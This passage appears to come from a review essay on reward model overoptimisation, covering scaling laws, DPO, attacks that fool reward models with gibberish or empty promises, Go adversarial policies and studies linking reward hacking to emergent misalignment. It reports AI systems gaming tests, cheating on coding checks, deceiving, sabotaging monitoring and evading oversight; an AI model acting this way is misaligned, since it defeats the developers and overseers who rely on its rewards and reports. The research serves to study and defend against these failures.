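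The evidence covers only two policy sizes, and leogao called it "very preliminary". Later experiments are mostly consistent with it, though they use language models as judges instead of reward models with a single score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that this judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. For all three policies, the share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

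Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics against several judges that could not see the correct answers. Late in training, a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 86% of the wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and 78% of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 47% and 54%, respectively. The choice of judge mattered much more than the size of the policy. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, among models that process both images and text, larger ones hacked the reward less often, but a 32-billion-parameter model still did so 11.9% of the time in the best setting.

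The main opposing evidence comes from the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before judging, the stories of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked in quality after about 130 training steps and then got worse. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step run. The largest policy still had the highest peak. This doesn't directly contradict Gao's result, because Raychev and colleagues counted steps instead of KL divergence, and the largest policy may have moved further from its starting point in each step. But a developer who trains every policy for the same number of steps would have overoptimised the largest one.

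None of this settles what happens when a policy deliberately looks for errors in its reward model. Among models that reason about their graders, as o3 did, a larger model may well exploit those errors more per nat of KL divergence.

### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they didn't find a neat formula for how much. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

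√(min{log M, K})

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. The policy isn't using all the developer's information about people's preferences if K is well below log M. If K is well above log M, the policy has moved further than the data can guide it.

They derived this from a deliberately simple model. There is a large set of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each response is relevant with probability p. The starting policy picks a relevant response without regard to its reward. The trained policy can use the M comparisons in any way it likes. Its average gain Δ is then at most

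σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two steps, one for each quantity in the minimum.

1. *The divergence limits the gain.* A general inequality states that a policy at a KL divergence of K can raise the average of any quantity f to at most K + log E[exp(f)], where the expectation is under the starting policy. Take f to be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean, for some positive number t. For a normal distribution the second term is then at most t²σ²/2, which gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

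2. *The data limit the gain.* M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The most a policy could do is pick the best relevant response among those compared, of which there are at most 2pM on average. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Allowing for the case in which no compared response is relevant adds the 1 inside the logarithm.

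Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can get close to this upper bound. The developer can get the full ranking of a set of about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair in it. The policy can then pick the best relevant response, and for large M and K its gain is at least about 71% of the upper bound. The result still holds in the limit when choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model.

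The table gives the limits when every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1). The last column gives the number of draws at which best-of-n uses up the budget the data can support.

| Comparisons (M) | Usable KL budget (nats) | Largest possible gain (standard deviations) | Draws that use up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 5,400 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 540,000 |
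| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 million |

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Doubling the usable optimisation budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, from 1,000 to about 2 million. Doubling the gain itself would require about 8 trillion. If only 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the largest possible gains fall from 3.9 to 2.5 and from 5.4 to 4.5.

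This supports Millidge's argument that limited human judgement eventually holds back the reward model while the policy can go on searching. But it also means that, in this model, surprisingly few comparisons are enough for a gain of two or three standard deviations, which would move an average response into roughly the top few per cent or better.

The formula levels off beyond the usable budget, whereas Gao's curves fall, because the proxies differ. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. A response that the data don't cover gets an average score, so optimisation doesn't favour it, and further optimisation never lowers the expected true reward. A reward model fitted in the ordinary way can be overconfident and give such a response a very high score, which on this account is why the gains reverse instead of just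 stopping for lack of data.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a set-up much like Gao's to test the effect of data. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from real conversations on Chatbot Arena, and a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote the responses. The largest data set had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts, and the smallest had 600 comparisons in all.

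For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They then compared four formulas for how this peak depends on M, each with two adjustable constants. The table gives the share of the variation each formula explained for the smallest proxy.

| Formula for the peak | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| a + b√(log M) | 99.2% |
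| a + b log M | 99.0% |
| a + b√M | 80.3% |
| a + bM | 57.1% |

The proposed formula explained 98.9% of the variation for the middle proxy and 97.2% for the largest. It fitted about equally well when an approximation of the best policy under a KL penalty replaced best-of-n. It also still fitted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

These results are strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows extremely slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. A plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over this range, although the square root predicted significantly better for both larger proxies. Because the constants were adjustable, the experiment tested the shape of the law and not the actual limits in the earlier table.

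Aouad and colleagues chose the best n by looking at the gold reward, so a developer would have to know exactly when to stop to reach the peaks they report. They added data by adding prompts, so more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. They also didn't train any policy's weights or use human labels, so those cases remain untested here.

The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, which leaves out the failures that matter most to the adversarial argument. In a normal distribution, a response five standard deviations below the mean occurs about three times in 10 million. The flaw in the earlier best-of-n example was about 350 times as common. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores for all four prompts they checked were skewed towards bad responses, one of them strongly. Heavy-tailed errors, against which a KL budget can fail completely, fit the assumption even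 less well.

The law limits how much a policy can gain, but not how much harm a rare response can do. More data may therefore help more than the law suggests. With 1,000 comparisons, the 2,000 responses would include the one-in-10,000 flaw 0.2 times on average, so the reward model would probably have no examples of it to learn from. With 100,000 comparisons, it would have about 20. The largest possible gain is about a quarter higher with the larger dataset, but only that dataset gives the reward model much chance of learning that the flaw is bad.

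### A gold model is not a person

In both experiments, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. leogao lists three ways a real reward model can differ from what people want: it can fail on unfamiliar responses, it can fit its data badly, and the data can misrepresent what people intended. Experiments with a gold model reproduce only the first two. According to leogao, the third plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

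A gold model is also more consistent than people are. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested whether this matters by training policies on preferences from three sources: 16 crowdworkers, a varied group of simulated annotators with added random noise, and GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. Policies trained on the crowdworkers' or the simulated group's preferences improved and then got worse as optimisation continued. Policies trained on the single GPT-4 annotator's preferences didn't get worse over the range tested, even though this annotator agreed with the majority of human judges more often than the simulated group did.

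An experiment with a perfectly consistent judge can make a reward model look safer than it would be with human data. *AlpacaFarm* attributes this difference partly to disagreement among people, which makes the reward model less accurate. Such disagreement doesn't fully explain overoptimisation, because Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even with noiseless labels. Their proxy reward models were much smaller than the gold model, which may have been enough to make them inaccurate.

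In the crowdworker experiment, overoptimisation against human preferences followed the same rise and fall as in the synthetic experiments. The general shape therefore seems to carry over, but the distance at which a particular reward model fails probably doesn't.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit. If overoptimisation came only from a search for the reward model's mistakes, these methods should avoid it.

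*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, found that they don't. The researchers trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. IPO uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, while SLiC stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

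With all three methods, quality again rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. Loosely constrained policies often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which has the same form as Gao's formula for best-of-n, fitted them about as well.

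The largest model here was less prone to overoptimisation than the smallest, the opposite of what the adversarial argument suggests. The smallest moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest hardly overoptimised at all with IPO. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features such as length. However, correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

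A small example based on theirs illustrates the cause. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the starting policy gives each the same probability. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives the first two 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the third 98%. The loss doesn't prevent the policy from choosing the third response, even though nothing in the data favours it.

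In a toy environment with a single preference between two sequences of actions, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so many unseen responses could gain probability in the same way.

The bound of Aouad and colleagues also covers these methods, because it holds however the policy uses the comparisons. Removing the reward model adds no information about what people want. Quality still falls, even though this also removes the step in which an optimiser samples new responses and searches for high scores. Some overoptimisation therefore comes from the shortage of preference data and would occur even without an adversarial optimiser.

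A tighter constraint can help. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that the chi-squared divergence suits these methods better than KL, because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the starting policy's responses carries over to the new policy. Fresh data can also help. Raychev and colleagues used an online version of DPO, in which a judge kept comparing new pairs of responses from the current policy, and found that loosening the constraint mostly improved the stories. Within 260 training steps, the gold model's Elo scores peaked at about 1,120 for the loosest setting and about 380 for the tightest. The amount of optimisation that preference training can bear therefore depends partly on whether the policy's new responses continue to be judged.

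## Whether stronger reward models resist stronger optimisers

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models withstood more optimisation before the true reward fell. The optimisers came across the reward models' errors during ordinary training or sampling. Other researchers have since searched much harder for errors, both in some of the best reward models available and in models deliberately made more robust.

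### An accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs in a fixed test that it ranks correctly. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the two scores in a pair are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the size of these gaps affects how quickly a policy learns.

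The covariance formula for a small training step explains why. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations (SD), so

change in true reward ≈ η × correlation(r, R) × SD(r) × SD(R)

A reward model may rank every response correctly but give nearly the same score to all the likely ones. The variance of the scores is then tiny, and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given gain in reward is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000 and nothing else changes, this minimum time rises tenfold.

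They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model as the gold model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order. The table compares two of the five trained proxies with the gold model and its squeezed version, with all scores converted to the same scale.

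| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model never ranked a pair wrongly, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy worked better than the gold model. The formula helps explain this, because the first proxy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 0.33 for the squeezed model's. The first proxy therefore needs a correlation of only about 0.42 with the true reward to raise it as quickly as the squeezed model does at the start.

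A proxy that produces fast early gains isn't necessarily safe, because with long enough training the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. More accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence, so accuracy helps against overoptimisation. It also matters which responses developers use to measure accuracy, because reward models that were accurate on other responses but not on the policy's own were poor training signals and tended to cause reward hacking. In another experiment, with public reward models, the best one depended on the policy being trained, so a single accuracy figure can't identify the best reward model for every policy.

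### Errors that a good average hides

A reward model can also be accurate overall but wrong about one type of failure, which training then makes common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *CRITICHACK*, where they trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, scored camera images of each attempt.

Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved very little and got low scores.

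Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward was the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. A developer who checked only Robometer's accuracy and the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

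The exp(r/β) weighting explains how successes and wrong-drawer failures can both rise. A type of attempt becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. If every attempt scored its group's average, the best policy with β = 0.5 would succeed 30% of the time and open the wrong drawer 23% of the time. Both groups replace attempts that achieved nothing, even though Robometer scores successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures.

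Developers can use this as a test before training. They collect attempts by the untrained policy, label them, and check whether any type of bad attempt scores above the attempts it competes with. Luo and colleagues tried the test in nine studies, and its prediction was right in all of them. They made seven of those predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, the test flagged one of three arrangements. Training in that arrangement raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%, while training in the other two eliminated such attempts.

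They also repaired the reward. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, and Robometer scores new images of the result, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing. A real robot failed by opening the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training against Robometer and 10.8% after training against the repaired reward. The repair requires knowing which parts of the outcome are irrelevant, and that isn't obvious for a written answer.

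### What a determined search finds

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, deliberately searched for the worst errors they could find, whereas the robot policies were trained in the ordinary way to raise their reward. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of accuracy. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the reward model's score, with no KL penalty and no information except the score. A fixed scrambling step turned the language model's text into gibberish before the reward model scored it, so the search could go beyond readable language.

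| Responses | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | 43.8 | 100% |

After training, all 800 test responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers, though none of them meant anything. The reward model gave random gibberish low scores, so finding the particular patterns it overrated required a search. The same attack succeeded 93% of the time against a reward model built on a different language model.

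Ordinary training has no scrambling step, a KL penalty would strongly discourage such text, and anyone who read a sample would notice the problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often normal training goes wrong. But it shows that the most accurate model on a standard test can make enormous errors, and that an optimiser can find them using only the score.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure with ordinary reinforcement learning. They used reward models that score each step of a solution, which should make it harder to earn reward for a bad argument. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

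With one reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 out of 1, while the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score dropped from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so 43% of the gain came from wording.

With the other reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. This reward model scores a solution by its worst step, and a solution with no mathematics has no wrong step to lower its score.

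Tiwari and colleagues had also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The second reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, resisted this attack completely but later gave full marks to an empty promise, so resistance to one kind of search is weak evidence of resistance to another. The string attack raised the score from 0.24 to 0.95 on a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, but only from 0.29 to 0.35 on the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. This suggests that size helped, although the researchers didn't train a policy against that larger version.

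The policy in these experiments could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little to learn except how to get high scores from the reward model without solving them. A more capable policy could have earned some of its reward by solving problems correctly.

### Training a reward model on attacks against it

Labelling is the hard part of adversarial training for a reward model, because somebody has to establish that a high-scoring response is actually bad. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced Adv-RM, a method that automates this step with a second reward model.

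1. Take the reward model to be hardened (the target) and a second reward model, such as one trained on the same data in a different order.
2. Train an adversary, which is a policy rewarded for responses that the target scores highly and the second model scores badly. Its reward is the target's score minus λ times the second model's score. It gets this only if the target's score beats the starting policy's average for that prompt, and otherwise gets a heavy penalty.
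3. Keep the responses that beat this average and on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary responses.
4. Pair each one with an ordinary response that the target scores above average, and record the ordinary response as the preferred one.
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

Suppose λ is 10 and a typical response scores 0 on both models. A response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gives the adversary a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. A good response that scores 1.5 on both gives it 1.5 − 15 = −13.5, so the adversary is not rewarded for writing good answers. Removing the unequal weighting cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

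The adversary had 8 billion parameters, but its attacks worked on much larger reward models. According to human judges, they succeeded 100% of the time against a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% against a 70-billion-parameter one and 79% against one with 340 billion. The models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to responses with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation.

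Hardening the reward model made training much more stable. In an experiment with real preference data, policies trained against hardened reward models stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. In a separate experiment with a gold reward model, hardening raised the peak gold reward only slightly. The main benefit was that the gold reward barely fell afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the improvement.

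The automatic labels depend on the assumption that a response is bad if reward models strongly disagree about it. Bukharin and colleagues checked this against the gold model and found that the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the adversary's responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. Disagreement is therefore useful for identifying extreme errors, but the ensemble methods that penalise it throughout training may mostly add noise for ordinary responses.

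Adv-RM can't find errors that both reward models share. It could also mislabel an excellent response that was unusual enough for the second model to underrate. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar.

After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find successful attacks, but that result applies only to this kind of adversary. Zhang's team restricted their search much less, and they leave to future work whether training on their gibberish would protect a reward model.

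### A second judge that learns during training

Adv-RM makes the reward model harder to exploit before the policy trains against it, while another approach trains a second judge at the same time as the policy. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2026) uses this second approach for a system that improvises chords to a melody while a musician plays. The original reward measured musical coherence, and policies tended to exploit it by playing a narrow range of safe chords.

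They added a *discriminator*, a model that learns to distinguish the policy's playing from the music in a data set. The policy earns reward for coherence and for playing that the discriminator classifies as coming from the data set. If the policy settles on a few trivial patterns, the discriminator learns to recognise them and the extra reward disappears. In simulations and in a study with expert musicians, the method improved the variety and harmonic coherence of the accompaniment.

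The discriminator keeps up with the policy because its training labels only record whether music came from the policy or the data set, so nobody has to judge each new exploit. However, it rewards resemblance to existing examples. This suits musical accompaniment, but it would penalise answers better than any in the data set. Plain imitation learning has the same limit.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

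Perhaps these reward models can be exploited only because they are not yet capable enough. The board game Go is a good test of this idea, because Go programs are far better than any human and learn by playing against an opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed version of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It was still a poor Go player that amateurs could beat. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. Human experts could learn this strategy and use it to beat several other superhuman programs.

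*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training data. The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and the program learned to resist them. They also trained a new program with a different type of neural network. They tested each defence against newly trained adversaries, and the table gives some of the results. Programs play better when they examine more positions per move.

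| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples of the attack (later version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row took 6% as much computation to train as the program it beat. The two that attacked the nine-round program took under 5% and 26%. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick, and people easily recognised them as such. The programs apparently learned to block particular versions without learning the general idea. Gleave feared the same would happen if a reward model were corrected one exploit at a time.

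However, defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a program might become fully robust if researchers could generate a large and varied enough set of attacks with less computation.

The Go results are strong evidence that average skill doesn't by itself make a system robust, but they are weaker evidence about RLHF. The Go adversaries trained only to beat one opponent, whereas an RLHF policy has other things to learn and a KL penalty usually keeps it near its starting point.

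### Whether attack or defence gains more from scale

Language models may behave differently from Go programs. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. (Adam Gleave co-wrote this paper and both Go papers, so the three aren't independent tests of his view.) Most experiments used classifiers, which the researchers made by replacing a language model's final layer, much as engineers do to build a reward model. Two tasks came from human preference data about helpful and harmless answers. The attacks added a short string of tokens to a text so that the classifier would change a correct answer.

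Without special training, larger models were not reliably more robust. When models had to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack worked almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size.

Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness. They also resisted attack strings better when the position differed slightly from those used in training. No model reliably resisted an attack string at the beginning of the text.

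Howe and colleagues then asked how much more computation an attacker needs when a defender uses more for adversarial training. In the spam task, they plotted the attack computation needed for a 2% success rate against the defence computation, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its computation whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size. At a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

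The lines also moved in the defender's favour as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more resources than defending it. This extrapolates from fairly small models on an easy task, but it is the best evidence here that scale could help the defender in the long run.

The benefit of scale also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. A kind of attack on their safeguards that needs a lot of computation took about 20 times as much on the larger chatbot, but a kind that needs little took only about 2.8 times as much. An optimiser is likely to first find the exploit that needs the least computation, so protection against more demanding ones may not delay it much.

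### Exploits that training failed to find

All of these attacks were designed to find errors, whereas ordinary training may leave many undiscovered. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the AI research organisation EleutherAI, describes an attempt to study how models learn to cheat on programming tasks. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems whose automatic checks contained 26 kinds of planted exploit, some of them trivial. Each problem included hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

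The researchers expected reinforcement learning to find these exploits, and tried many variations with Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8 and 14 billion parameter versions. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one typical run, the measure of cheating rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and some of that rise came from faulty programs that were honest attempts but passed a weak check.

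This fits Shang and colleagues' result that responses a policy hardly ever gives have little influence on training, but it may not carry over to other models. EleutherAI also trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to cheat when the prompt asked for exploits, each finding about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%.

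This experiment used verifiable rewards, so it is a limited guide to learned reward models. A program either triggers a planted exploit or it doesn't, so a policy that has never triggered one gets no signal that it is close. Flaws in a learned reward model, such as a bias toward length, are more often a matter of degree, which makes them easier for a policy to find. Tiwari's policy reached a perfect score within 100 training steps.

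### Which side is ahead

Tests that aimed a search directly at a fixed model usually found inputs on which it failed, even when the model was the top-ranked reward model or a superhuman Go program. Better average performance did little to prevent this. Judging outputs may be easier than producing them, but that advantage evidently doesn't extend to the rare inputs that a search selects.

As Greenblatt argued, a reward model doesn't have to withstand every search. Adv-RM gives a rough idea of how much computation it takes to make one last longer. Its two rounds brought total training to 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for the usual method, so tripling the computation gave two to three times as many useful steps. On the logarithmic scales that Howe's team used, that is a slope of between 0.6 and 1. This is a single data point and measures something slightly different, but it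 also suggests that computation must grow by at least the same factor as the number of useful steps. A developer with the extra computation can train for longer before overoptimisation sets in, which fits Millidge's expectation that adversarial training will help only for a while.

How long that protection lasts depends on whether the policy can deliberately search for exploits. A hardened reward model may be quite safe against policies like EleutherAI's models, which mostly failed to notice planted exploits. A policy that reasons about its grader, as o3 increasingly did during training, can search for exploits deliberately, and the results from Go are a better guide to how well the reward model will hold up against it.

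## Whether exploiting a reward model does lasting harm

A policy that exploits its reward model usually gets worse at the intended task. In their 2023 exchange, Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed about whether it also becomes more dangerous.

Greenblatt expected such failures to be benign. On this view, a policy that pads its answers because the reward model overrates length is less useful but does no further harm. A model doesn't need to be clever to find such a flaw, so the problem should show up early, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Greenblatt accepted that this is an alignment failure in some sense, but didn't consider it important for the risk of AI systems taking control.

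Gleave pictured training as a path through the space of possible programs. If a model starts out harmless and training only rewards good behaviour, the model could plausibly become more capable and stay safe. But if training rewards bad behaviour at some point, it strengthens a component of the model that works against the trainers. People may later discover and penalise that behaviour, but Gleave was unsure whether the penalty would remove the component or make it better at fooling the training process.

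The dispute therefore depends on whether a learned exploit spreads to other behaviour, and on whether correction gets rid of it.

### What models learn when they learn to cheat

Anthropic published the best-known evidence that reward hacking can spread into broader misalignment in November 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the design at the UK AI Security Institute and outline it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

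1. Tell a model about certain ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on invented documents or by describing them in the prompt.
2. Train the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that are open to this cheating. Anthropic used environments from its real production training.
3. Test the model in situations that have nothing to do with passing coding tests.

Rogero (2026) writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI review, that learning to cheat drastically increased other misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*.

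Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a similar result with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so that a correct program would fail, and mentioned possible exploits in the prompt. Training usually lasted only 24 steps, and the models that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost every time. Those models also scored higher for misalignment on unrelated tests, including one in which a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

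*Inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, largely prevented the spread. One prompt included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such prompts still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic had found the same in its own study. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission isn't being rewarded for disobeying, though Rogero notes that the method is still poorly understood.

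Other attempts to reproduce the spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour have had weaker results. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the worst models misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests, but the rate was 65% on the test about framing a colleague and averaged 2.4% on the other five. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit for these models.

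Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that learning to cheat led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on a varied set of coding environments and let them discover the exploits for themselves. Both models came to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet both scored near zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. They then tried to induce misalignment by adding a prompt that called reward hacking evil and forbade it. GPT-OSS obeyed briefly and then went back to cheating, but its behaviour on the misalignment tests didn't change.

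This supports Greenblatt, who mentored the project. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition to misbehave. They suggest that invented documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that goes with malice. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny's models misbehaved more widely after seeing only hints in a prompt. The choice of model may also matter. GPT-OSS-120B also showed little increase in misbehaviour in the Security Institute's experiments with prompts, although ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples can make it broadly misaligned.

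### From minor harm to serious harm

A model could spread an exploit dangerously without becoming hostile, by learning to do whatever scores well even when that hurts people. Another group of researchers tested this with 8,993 scenarios written by a language model. Each scenario describes a job, explains how the reward is calculated and makes clear that cheating is forbidden. In one, a drone inspecting a burnt warehouse earns a point for each hot spot it finds, and it can earn more by starting a fire with its welding torch and deleting the record.

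The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on scenarios in which cheating did only minor harm, such as sending a few people an unwanted notification. Its rate of successful cheating on scenarios where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In a separate test, they fine-tuned it only on scenarios without oversight. Its rate of successful cheating on scenarios where cheating required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%.

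The effects are large, but the training and test scenarios had the same structure, and the prompt always contained the information needed to work out how to cheat. The result is good evidence that cheating spreads from harmless cases to harmful ones of the same kind. It doesn't show whether a model that cheats for points also acts against its developers when there are no points to earn.

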